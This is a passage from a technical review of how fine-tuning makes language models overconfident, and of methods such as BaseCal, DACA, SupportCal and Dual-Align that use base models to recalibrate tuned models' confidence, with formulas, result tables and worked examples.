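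The benefit was less consistent for Llama-2-70B-Chat. On TriviaQA, stated confidence cut its ECE from 0.151 to 0.071. But when the researchers started with the most confident answers and gradually added the rest, accuracy averaged 0.793 across the whole range with stated confidence and 0.865 with answer agreement. This suggests that stated confidence was worse at identifying mistakes despite being better calibrated, though some of the gap may come from the model answering less accurately when the prompt asked for its confidence.

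Later tests have mostly been less favourable to stated confidence. Kim and Kang found that it had an average ECE of 0.433, compared with 0.308 for token probabilities measured after the prompt that had produced the answer. Token probabilities also ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.757 against 0.702. When Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate, stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

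The gap between the two signals also varies by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that they had about the same ECE on English questions, but that stated confidence had a higher ECE in African languages (0.561 against 0.429). Stated confidence remains a problem in frontier models. Of the 15 tested in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

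A model whose stated confidence is poor may still contain the uncertainty information. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes this point about its own results, in which all seven tuned models failed a minimum standard for stated confidence set before the experiment. Stated confidence may have been a poor way to read the information even before tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared it with token probabilities in 30 base and tuned models. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.118 for base models and 0.172 for tuned ones, and the difference could be due to chance. However, the tuned models' stated confidence was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191 for the base models.

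Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a possible reason in the models' activations. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly. Another probe predicted the model's stated confidence, but used an almost unrelated direction in the activations. The model can therefore encode how likely it is to be right and still state a confidence that has little to do with that likelihood.

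Miao and Ungar also took the direction for stated confidence from base models and added it to the activations of tuned models. This moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average stated confidence from 88% down to 11%, or up to 96%, depending on the sign. They suggest that tuned models are overconfident because these models still have a signal for accuracy but fail to use it when stating their confidence. The experiment supports only part of that claim, because it shows that the direction controlling stated confidence survives tuning but not that the signal for accuracy does.

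According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), models also form an internal estimate of their confidence while they answer, before anyone asks for a rating, and this estimate, which they retrieve later, contains information that token probabilities don't. Repairing either token probabilities or stated confidence doesn't automatically repair the other. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), for example, models still preferred confident phrases to hedges at the highest temperature settings.

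Training can make a model's uncertainty information much easier to access. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for confidence stated without training and 0.73 for confidence read by a linear probe after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could have created some of that signal, but *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training a model to state calibrated confidence mostly sharpened existing structure.

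### What "lost" can mean

When tuning makes a model overconfident, the information about its uncertainty may be rescaled, unused or gone, and each case needs a different repair. If tuning has turned confidences of 70% and 90% into 99% and 99.9%, a temperature or a fitted curve can spread them out again. If the outputs no longer differ but the activations do, recovering the difference requires training a probe or retraining the model to express it. The information has to come from outside the tuned model only if the activations don't differ either.

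The tests of chat models' outputs suggest that fine-tuning mainly rescales confidence, though it also destroys an unknown amount of the uncertainty information. The work on stated confidence and the SFT results from artificial worlds show that a model can also encode information that its output doesn't use. Complete erasure has appeared only in artificial worlds, under training conditions chosen to cause it.

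A base model could still be useful even if tuning erases nothing. Kadavath and colleagues needed known answers to see that 2.5 was a good temperature, Plaut and colleagues needed 20 known answers to set a threshold, and Ma and colleagues often needed about 50 to fit a curve. Probes for correctness need known answers too. A base model's probabilities are available for any question without them, but they help only if they are informative about the answer the tuned model gave.

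## Can the base model score the tuned model's answers?

The simplest way to pair the two models is to let the tuned model write the answer and take the confidence from the base model. Tan and colleagues tested this idea most fully with BaseCal. One version runs the base model itself, and the other approximates it with a small addition to the tuned model.

### The two versions of BaseCal

The first version, BaseCal-ReEval, gives the base model the original prompt followed by the tuned model's answer. The base model doesn't write anything. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the method looks up the one for the token that the tuned model wrote. The confidence is the average over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

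$$c_{\text{base}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Scoring the tuned model's answers with the base model requires keeping a second model of the same size in memory and running it once per answer. The base model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, so scoring an answer is much faster than generating one.

The second version, BaseCal-Proj, avoids running the base model when the system is in use. It works with the last hidden state, the list of numbers that a model's final layer passes to its output layer. Tan and colleagues ran both models on the same questions and the tuned model's answers, and recorded the two hidden states at every position. They then fitted a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that minimise the average of

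$$\lVert W h^{\text{tuned}} + b - h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

For a new answer, the method converts the tuned model's hidden states with $W$ and $b$, applies the base model's output layer, and averages the token probabilities as before. The tuned model still writes its answer from the unconverted states.

Fitting the map used 10,000 questions from each dataset (about 3,000 from the smallest), plus up to 2,000 more to decide when to stop, but not the correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states each contain 4,096 numbers, so its $W$ has about 17 million entries, which adds very little computation to running a model with 8 billion parameters.

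The map has to match the length of the hidden states as well as their direction. Doubling a hidden state doubles all the scores, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. When Tan and colleagues trained the map to match only the direction, ECE on TriviaQA was between 0.50 and 0.61. Replacing the linear map with a three-layer network lowered the average ECE from 0.138 to 0.123 but raised ECE for Llama on TriviaQA from 0.039 to 0.153.

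### Results on five sets of questions

Tan and colleagues tested the tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo 2 7B on MMLU and four sets of factual questions that the models answered briefly. Another language model judged the factual answers, and it disagreed with human judges on 1 of 100 answers. These are the ECEs, averaged over the three models:

| Questions | Tuned model's own token probabilities | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature scaling with known answers |
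|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |
| Average | 0.370 | 0.164 | 0.186 | 0.087 |

In 29 of 30 comparisons, one of the two versions beat every other method that needs no known answers. The exception was Olmo 2's stated confidence on Natural Questions.

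But the remaining error differs widely between datasets. With ReEval, Llama's ECE falls from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA, which is about as good as temperature scaling (0.023). On Natural Questions it falls from 0.453 to only 0.246, while temperature scaling reaches 0.046. An average error of 25 percentage points is too large to rely on when deciding which answers to check.

On MMLU the base model did better than temperature scaling, mostly because temperature scaling didn't help Qwen (0.257 to 0.226) or Olmo 2 (0.247 to 0.171) much. A temperature fitted on similar questions should help more, so the questions used for fitting probably weren't much like the test questions.

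Tan and colleagues didn't report AUROC, but their Brier scores give some idea of how well the base model's confidence ranks the answers. Llama's Brier score on Natural Questions is 0.235 with ReEval. An ECE of 0.246 accounts for at least 0.246², or 0.061, of that. The remainder is at most about 0.174, the same as the Brier score after temperature scaling. The base model's confidence therefore seems to rank these answers about as well as the tuned model's own does, and its main problem is that it is too high.

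On MMLU, the base model may rank the tuned model's answers better than the tuned model's own confidence does. ReEval and temperature scaling gave Llama similar ECEs (0.038 and 0.031), but ReEval's Brier score was much lower (0.147, against 0.202). Some of that difference could come from how the researchers computed the tuned model's confidence, since another method that rescales the same model's option probabilities had a Brier score of 0.180.

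### Larger models, unfamiliar questions and abstention

BaseCal's error on TriviaQA gets smaller as the models get larger. These are the ECEs for Qwen2.5:

| Size | Tuned model's own token probabilities | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| 14B | 0.269 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| 32B | 0.266 | 0.054 | 0.085 |
| 72B | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.050 |

Tan and colleagues think this is because larger base models are better calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues found little sign of that when they measured answer agreement. Larger models also answer more trivia questions correctly, which would shrink the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stayed just as high.

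The kind of tuning mattered less. BaseCal-Proj had an ECE of 0.058 on Olmo 2 after SFT, 0.027 after DPO and 0.031 after RLVR.

To see whether the map works on unfamiliar questions, Tan and colleagues fitted it on one of the four factual datasets and tested it on the others. For Llama, the average ECE hardly changed (it was 0.0005 lower than when training and test questions came from the same dataset). Fitting a temperature on one dataset and using it on another raised ECE by 0.089 on average. A temperature that suits TriviaQA is too low for Natural Questions, where the model makes more mistakes.

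The map is more stable than temperature scaling, but not more accurate. Llama's average ECE on the four datasets is 0.063 when the temperature is fitted on the right dataset. Adding 0.089 gives about 0.15, still lower than the map's 0.20. So temperature scaling was better on average in this test when some answers were known, even if they came from the wrong dataset.

Tan and colleagues also used BaseCal-Proj to decide when the model should abstain on TriviaQA. They varied the minimum confidence from 0.5 to 0.95 and measured accuracy on the answers above it. At every threshold, accuracy was higher with BaseCal-Proj than with the tuned model's own probabilities.

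Lowering the tuned model's confidence could produce this result without ranking its answers any better. Suppose we subtract 0.2 from every confidence the model reports. A threshold of 0.75 now keeps only the answers that used to score above 0.95, which are probably more accurate than the full set that used to score above 0.75. The order of the answers hasn't changed, but the system answers fewer questions. A fair test would compare accuracy when both methods answer the same share of questions, and the published comparison doesn't include the share each method answered.

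### Why average token probabilities run high

Suppose someone asks who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*, and the tuned model answers "Emily Brontë." The base model gives the answer's four tokens probabilities of 0.62 ("Emily"), 0.95 ("Bront"), 0.99 ("ë") and 0.97 (the full stop), which average 0.88. Only the first token identifies the sister. The other three follow almost automatically, so their high probabilities raise the average above the base model's confidence in Emily, which is closer to 60%.

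The right answer is Anne. If the base model gives "Anne" a probability of 0.35 and the remaining tokens are just as predictable, "Anne Brontë." has an average of 0.82. The confidences of the two rival answers then add up to 1.70, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, because at most one of the answers can be right.

If one token has probability $p$ and the other $T-1$ are certain, the average is

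$$1 - \frac{1-p}{T}$$

For a four-token answer, this average can't be lower than 0.75, even if the decisive word is almost certainly wrong. This limit may explain much of the pattern in BaseCal's results. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so there is nothing to average. On TriviaQA, the models are right often enough that high confidence does little harm to calibration. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, they are wrong much more often, and the average can't fall far enough to match their accuracy. The base models might also be overconfident about these harder questions in some other way. To find out, researchers would have to score the decisive words separately.

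There are several alternatives to a plain average. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of confidence in computer code, uses the geometric mean and the lowest token probability. In the Brontë example, the geometric mean is 0.87, hardly an improvement, but the lowest probability is 0.62. However, a long answer is more likely to contain an unusual word, which would lower its minimum even if nothing in the answer is wrong. TokenSAR, described in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), weights each token by how much the meaning changes without it, so "Emily" should get most of the weight.

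Correcting for length can also remove useful information. In *TokUR* (2025), dividing by length made likelihood scores worse at detecting mistakes in mathematics, because length was a good predictor of mistakes. All of these studies used the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer, so they don't show which method would work best with a base model's probabilities.

The averaging problem should be much worse in long answers, where most tokens are predictable. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested BaseCal on written solutions to four sets of math problems. BaseCal's average ECE was 39.0%, only slightly better than the 42.4% for the tuned models' own average token probabilities.

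Counting the tokens at which two models' predictions differed strongly gave an ECE of 13.0%. Confidence starts at 95% and falls by nine percentage points for each such token, to a minimum of 5%. Unlike an average, a count isn't diluted by hundreds of predictable tokens.

The absolute figures may depend on which solutions the researchers scored. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76% of the problems in one set and 13% in another, yet the ECE of its average token probability was about 45% on both. That makes sense only if the researchers scored roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Such a mixture suits a formula whose confidence runs evenly from 95% to 5%, and the method might do less well on the mixture that a model normally produces.

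### Scoring an answer the base model wouldn't give

The argument for BaseCal would have a gap even with a perfect way of combining token probabilities. The evidence that base models are calibrated is mostly about their own top answers, but BaseCal uses the base model to score answers chosen by the tuned model.

Suppose the base model gives option B a 20% chance on each of 100 questions, and B is right on 20 of them, so the base model's probability for B is perfectly calibrated. The tuned model picks B on only 20 of the questions and is right on 12. On those 20 answers, the base model's confidence is 20% but the accuracy is 60%, because the tuned model's choice is evidence about which option is right and the base model's probability doesn't take it into account.

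*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the base model's confidence underestimates the tuned model's accuracy on questions where the two models give different answers. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The median pair chose different options on 28.9% of the medical questions and 46.7% of the mathematics questions.

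Some disagreements are much milder than others. Luo and colleagues measure the difference by dividing the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice by its probability for its own choice. If these are 35% and 40%, the ratio is 0.88 and the two models nearly agree. If they are 4% and 90%, the ratio is 0.04. Tan and colleagues don't report separate results for agreements and disagreements. The base model's confidence could therefore be far too low on a group of answers, even though BaseCal's overall ECE on MMLU is low.

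Scoring another model's answer can still help find mistakes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one tuned model score another's answers, using a measure based on the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On MMLU, this gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty.

Using one model to score another's answers failed when both made the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5-7B scored Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.85. On MMLU, some of the best pairs were models of similar size from different families. A base model and its tuned version share pretraining text, so they probably share more mistakes than most pairs do. A calibrated base model can still give those shared mistakes a suitably modest probability, but it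 may be poor at catching errors that the tuned model misses. Gorbett and Jana didn't test any base models.

### Separating the meaning from the wording

A base model's probability for an answer also depends on how the tuned model words it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can distort results even on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a base model gives "UK" a probability of 0.45 and "United" 0.40, with "Kingdom" almost certain to follow. Its total probability for the country is about 0.85, but if the tuned model writes "United Kingdom", BaseCal's average over the two words is about 0.70.

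This error makes confidence too low and predictable tokens make it too high, so the two can cancel out. A low ECE therefore doesn't prove that the base model's score reflects its confidence in the meaning. Tan and colleagues asked for brief answers and put five examples in the prompt, which should have limited differences in style. If the tuned model wrote in a chattier style, the score would depend more on how probable that style is under the base model. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that their method has the same weakness, and say that measuring the second model's general uncertainty at each position is less sensitive to wording.

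One way to avoid both problems is to use the base model's P(True), the probability it assigns to the answer being true. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tried this on MMLU. For one pair, when neither model used a chat format, the base model was again better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.191 against the tuned model's 0.280. But 0.191 is well above the 0.04 that ReEval achieved on MMLU with other models and prompts. The 2026 study also found that presenting the answer as part of the user's message sometimes made the tuned model at least as well calibrated as the base model, in which case the base model would be unnecessary.

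A more direct method would be to sample answers from the base model and count how many mean the same as the tuned model's. If 31 of 50 samples name Emily Brontë, the confidence is 0.62, however the tuned model phrases its answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares this kind of counting with adding up token probabilities within each group of equivalent answers, but it takes the samples and the answers from the same model. Counting also takes far more computation than ReEval, because the base model has to generate dozens of answers. It also doesn't solve the problem of disagreement examples.

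### When tuning changes what the model knows

If tuning teaches a model a new fact, the base model's score will probably be misleading. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on documents naming its new chief executive. The tuned model then gives the right name, but the base model, which has only seen the predecessor's name, assigns the new name a probability of 3%. That figure may fairly reflect the base model's training text, but it's a poor estimate of whether the answer is right.

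The base model could also be more reliable than the tuned one, because learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning and make up more answers as they learn them. In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts left out of the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts. If the tuned model gets one of those older facts wrong, a low probability from the base model for that answer is a useful warning.

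A low score could therefore mean that the tuned model has learned something or forgotten something, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Neither study used base models to score answers, so we don't know which would be more common. BaseCal-Proj might behave differently from ReEval here, because it starts from the tuned model's hidden states, which could contain the new fact. Tan and colleagues tested only general knowledge, where tuning probably changed fairly little.

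Tuning can also give a model a new way of reaching its answers. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) had Qwen3 base models score the answers of five Qwen3 reasoning models, with and without the written reasoning. On TriviaQA, where BaseCal had done well with short, direct answers, the AUROC was 0.504 without the reasoning and 0.357 with it. Agreement among 100 samples from the reasoning model gave an AUROC of 0.894.

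Without the reasoning, the base models must have given very low probabilities to mostly correct answers, since the reasoning models solved about 91% of the GSM8K problems but the calibration error was 0.807. This isn't surprising, because a base model shown only a problem and its final number has to judge a calculation it hasn't seen. With the reasoning included, the error fell to 0.401, but the base models tended to score wrong responses higher than right ones (an AUROC of 0.385), which rescaling the scores with a temperature can't fix.

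## Can the base model be used to correct the tuned model's probabilities?

BaseCal runs the base model, or an approximation of it, for every answer. Running the base model once, on a batch of questions, might be enough to measure how far tuning has stretched the tuned model's scores and choose a single temperature that shrinks them back. This works like ordinary temperature scaling, but uses the base model's probabilities instead of known answers. The system then needs only the tuned model, whose answers stay the same.

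### Fitting a temperature without known answers

Both models get the same multiple-choice questions with $k$ options. The base model gives option $i$ a probability $p_i$. The tuned model gives it a score $z_i$ and, at temperature $T$, a probability $q_i(T)$. The simplest method chooses the temperature with the lowest average KL divergence between the two:

$$\min_{T>0}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i(T)}\right]$$

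Suppose the tuned model gives "yes" 99% on a yes-or-no question and the base model gives it 70%. The log-odds are 4.60 and 0.85, so a temperature of 5.4 makes the two match exactly. No single temperature can do this for thousands of questions at once. Setting the slope to zero shows what compromise the fit makes:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i q_i(T)\, z_i\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i\, z_i\right]$$

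Temperature scaling with known answers leads to the same equation, but with the average score of the correct option on the right-hand side. The base model therefore contributes just one number, an estimate of the tuned model's average score for the correct option. The base model can be wrong about individual questions as long as its errors cancel out.

### Why matching every question makes the tuned model underconfident

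The two models' errors don't cancel out on questions where they disagree. In an example with 100 yes-or-no questions, the base model gives each of its answers a 70% probability and gets 70 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on the full set. The tuned model gives each of its answers 99%. The models disagree on 30 questions, of which the tuned model gets 18 right (60%) and the base model gets 12 right (40%). They agree on the other 70 and are right on 58 of them, so the tuned model gets 76 questions right in total.

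| How the temperature is chosen | Temperature | Tuned model's confidence | Gap from its accuracy of 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 4.0 | 76% | 0 |
| Base model, agreements only | 5.4 | 70% | −6 points |
| Base model, all questions | 14.2 | 58% | −18 points |

When the models disagree, the base model assigns the tuned model's choice a probability of only 30%, although that choice is right 60% of the time. Averaged over all 100 questions, the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, which is the value the fit produces.

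Six of the 18 points would remain even if we copied the base model's 70% confidence exactly. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* gives a general formula for this part of the error. If $\pi$ is the share of disagreement examples, then

$$\text{error} = \pi \times \left|\,\text{base accuracy} - \text{tuned accuracy}\,\right|$$

which is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 here. Both accuracies have to refer to the disagreement examples. The published version averages over all questions, which counts the disagreement rate twice and would give only 1.8 points. The result is also a minimum, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but it can be larger.

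Since the two models give the same answers everywhere else, this minimum equals the difference between their overall accuracies. In the seven pairs that Hu and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, that difference was at most three points. The other 12 points in the example come from the fit, and would remain even if tuning hadn't improved accuracy. If each model were right on 15 of the 30 disagreements, and the base model still got 70 questions right overall, the tuned model's accuracy would also be 70%, but the fit would still lower its confidence to 58%.

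Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this simple method on a tuned Llama-3.1-8B in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. The model's ECE on MMLU fell from 10.8% to 10.3% after the correction.

### Fitting on agreements only

The remedy in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* is to leave the disagreement examples out. The method, called DACA (Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment), multiplies each question's loss by 1 if the models have the same top option and by 0 if they don't:

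$$\mathcal{L}(T; x) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{same top option}\} \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i(T)}$$

It then applies the fitted temperature to every question, including those on which the models would disagree. These are some of the ECEs, in percent, on MMLU, on the medical exam questions of MedMCQA and on the word problems of MathQA:

| Tuned model | Questions | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature scaling with known answers |
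|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 23.68 | 8.60 | 9.75 |
| Llama-3-70B | MMLU | 12.87 | 7.84 | 8.36 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | MMLU | 16.20 | 9.47 | 8.59 |
| Llama-3-70B | MedMCQA | 19.81 | 3.46 | 3.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MedMCQA | 21.81 | 3.94 | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MathQA | 32.85 | 2.80 | 5.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MathQA | 15.19 | 7.49 | 3.02 |

A method without known answers can beat one that has them when the samples are small. On MMLU, the researchers fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, using a small set of questions each time. If a model is right 70% of the time, its accuracy on 20 questions will typically be off by about 10 points by chance. The base model avoids some of that noise because it gives a graded probability for each question rather than only a right or wrong answer. So the MMLU comparison shows that DACA can compete with a method that has a small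 number of known answers, though DACA had the lower ECE for only four of the eleven models with published MMLU results.

The fitting sets for MedMCQA and MathQA were larger, at 30% of the questions. DACA worked about as well as fitting to known answers on MedMCQA, but on MathQA it left Qwen2.5-Math-7B with more than twice the error.

DACA also worked after different kinds of tuning. The researchers tested it on MedMCQA with three stages of Tülu 3 8B, which was tuned from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. DACA reduced ECE from 14.9% to 4.6% after SFT, from 25.1% to 5.4% after DPO, and from 25.2% to 6.0% after RLVR. Adjusting the temperature can therefore remove most of the extra overconfidence that came with DPO.

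Leaving out disagreements doesn't guarantee the right temperature. In the 100-question example, DACA still ends up six points too low. That example assumes the base model is equally confident on every question, but real base models are probably more confident when the tuned model agrees with them, because those questions tend to be easier. A temperature that suits those questions could then leave the tuned model overconfident on the rest.

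### When is the best temperature infinite?

The case for dropping questions on which the two models disagree rests partly on a mathematical claim. According to this claim, if the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability below $1/k$, the best temperature for that question is infinite, which makes all $k$ options equally likely.

This is true for two options. The tuned model's choice has at least 50% at any temperature, so if the base model gives it less, an even split is as close as the tuned model can get. It isn't always true for three. Suppose the tuned model's scores are 3, 2.9 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 30%, 70% and 0%. The base model gives the tuned model's choice less than a third, so the best temperature would have to be infinite, but a finite temperature gets closer to the base model's probabilities.

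| Temperature | Tuned model's probabilities | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.488 |
| 1 | 51%, 46%, 3% | 0.129 |
| 0.71 | 53%, 46%, 1% | 0.121 |

The best temperature is about 0.71, which makes the tuned model slightly more confident. Both models give the third option a very low probability, and lowering the temperature brings their probabilities for it closer together. It does little harm to the match on the other two options because their scores are almost tied. A real base model never gives an option exactly 0%, but the best temperature is still below 1 when the base model's probabilities are 30%, 69% and 1%.

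The proof in the paper's appendix shows that the loss is infinite at a temperature near zero and approaches a fixed value as the temperature goes to infinity. It then assumes that the loss keeps falling in between, which is what it needed to prove.

Linhan Luo and colleagues, who developed SupportCal, worked out the exact condition. (They are a different group from the one behind DACA, which Beier Luo led.) Writing the loss in terms of $\beta = 1/T$ makes it convex, so it has no separate dips to get stuck in. Infinite temperature corresponds to $\beta = 0$, and the slope there is $-m$, where

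$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i z_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

If $m$ is positive, the loss falls as soon as $\beta$ rises above zero, so the best temperature is finite. If $m$ is zero or negative, the best temperature is infinite. In the example, $m$ is 2.93 − 1.97 = 0.96.

The condition also shows when the original claim holds. If the tuned model gives its choice a score of $z_c$ and every other option the same lower score $z_o$, then

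$$m = \left(p_c - \frac{1}{k}\right)(z_c - z_o)$$

and the sign depends only on whether the base model's probability for that choice, $p_c$, is above $1/k$. A very overconfident model, with one high score and a cluster of low ones, comes close to this case. The claim is therefore a fair approximation for many real disagreements, and the DACA experiments fit it. When the researchers fitted Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on disagreement examples alone, the temperature kept climbing to a very high value.

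Over a whole set of questions, only the average of $m$ matters. A few disagreements with a negative $m$ raise the temperature, but they can't make it infinite as long as the agreements outweigh them. Disagreements with a positive $m$ don't push the temperature towards infinity, which is a reason to look for a method that keeps some disagreements and drops others.

### Weighting the disagreements

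Linhan Luo and colleagues tested that middle ground. They started with only the agreement examples and added back a growing share of the disagreement examples. On both MedMCQA and MathQA, average ECE fell until the share reached roughly 40% to 60%, then rose. Disagreement examples generally raise the temperature, so DACA's temperature was probably a little too low for most of these models, leaving them somewhat overconfident.

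Nobody could pick the best share without known answers, so SupportCal uses a rule to weight each disagreement. It starts with $u$, the ratio introduced earlier between the base model's probabilities for the tuned model's choice and for its own. It then calculates the same ratio for a few other base models and averages them to get $c$. The weights are

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the models agree} \\ u \times c & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

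and the temperature minimises the weighted average of the KL divergence from the tuned model's own base model.

If $u$ is 0.88 and two other base models have ratios of 0.8 and 0.6, $c$ is 0.7 and the question gets a weight of about 0.6. In a sharp disagreement, where $u$ is 0.04 and $c$ is 0.2, the weight is below 0.01.

The other base models come from a pool of similar size. For each tuned model, SupportCal tries every combination of a given number of these base models and keeps the combination with the highest average $c$ on the disagreement examples. This favours base models that tend to agree with the tuned model, whether or not the tuned model is right.

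| ECE in percent, averaged over models | Uncorrected | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 12 models | 31.93 | 6.65 | 5.07 |
| MathQA, 7 models | 26.35 | 7.79 | 5.70 |

The SupportCal figures come from using two other base models on MedMCQA and one on MathQA. Doubling the number of base models made almost no difference. SupportCal beat DACA for all 19 combinations of model and dataset in these settings, but often only slightly. More than half of the average improvement on MathQA comes from Yi-1.5-9B, whose ECE fell from 19.8% to 11.3%. Without that model, the average gain on MathQA is about one percentage point.

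SupportCal's advantage can depend on having a collection of base models available during fitting. For some tuned models, the researchers also tried weights of $u$ alone, using only the tuned model's own base model. This did worse than DACA in the cases they published, which they chose to show the benefit of the extra models. On MathQA, for example, this gave Qwen2.5-32B an ECE of 9.2%, compared with 7.5% for DACA and 7.4% for the full method.

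Since the fit produces only one number, it's hard to tell whether SupportCal finds the informative disagreements or just raises the temperature by about the right amount. Giving every disagreement the same moderate weight might do nearly as well. The researchers could check this by comparing their weights with a constant weight equal to the average.

DACA's performance also varied widely in their results. On MedMCQA, it left an ECE of 2.7% for Yi-1.5-9B and 13.8% for Yi-1.5-6B, two models from the same family. On a test of classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the average ECE was 16.6% with DACA and 15.1% with SupportCal, both too high for the confidence to be of much use.

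CAPE, which uses no base model, can sometimes do better. It averages the tuned model's own predictions over different orderings of the answer options. On MathQA, its average ECE was 7.5%, slightly lower than DACA's, and it beat SupportCal for three of the seven models. On MedMCQA it was far worse, at 18.0%. Repeated sampling can also provide training targets without known answers or a base model, and *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation* uses it to train a small predictor of confidence.

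### Comparing the models layer by layer

DACA and SupportCal compare only the models' final probabilities. Dual-Align, which Beier Luo and colleagues introduced in January 2026, also uses their intermediate layers. The logit lens applies a model's output layer to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which roughly shows which option the model ranks highest at that depth.

At each layer $l$, the method measures the difference $d^l$ between the two models' option probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the difference stayed small throughout when the models agreed on the answer. When they disagreed, it was negligible in the early layers and then jumped at an intermediate one. Dual-Align finds the layer with the largest jump for each question:

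$$l^* = \arg\max_{l}\,\left(d^{l} - d^{l-1}\right)$$

From there to the last layer $L$, it records the score $v^l$ of the option that the model finally chooses. It applies a softmax to these scores across the layers and calculates the entropy of the result, which the paper calls inferential stability entropy (ISE):

$$s^l = \frac{e^{v^l}}{\sum_{j=l^*}^{L} e^{v^j}}, \qquad \mathrm{ISE} = -\sum_{l=l^*}^{L} s^l \log s^l$$

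If the scores in the last three layers are 2, 5 and 8, the ISE is 0.21. Dividing them by a temperature of 3 raises it to 0.83. A temperature can therefore bring the tuned model's ISE closer to the base model's, and Dual-Align combines this aim with the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\Delta)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \Delta\,\left(\mathrm{ISE}_{\text{tuned}}(T) - \mathrm{ISE}_{\text{base}}\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the size of the jump at $l^*$. If the models hardly diverge, the loss is almost entirely the KL divergence between their final probabilities. The more sharply they diverge, the more weight the ISE has in the loss, and the less the temperature depends on the probability the base model assigns to the tuned model's answer.

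| ECE on MMLU, in percent | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.81 | 7.81 | 2.87 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.74 | 5.15 | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.84 | 16.84 | 5.25 | 5.23 |

Dual-Align calibrates Qwen and Gemma almost as well as a method that uses known answers. Its gains over DACA were much smaller for two other sizes of Qwen2.5. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 10.3% to 9.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 11.0% to 9.2% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

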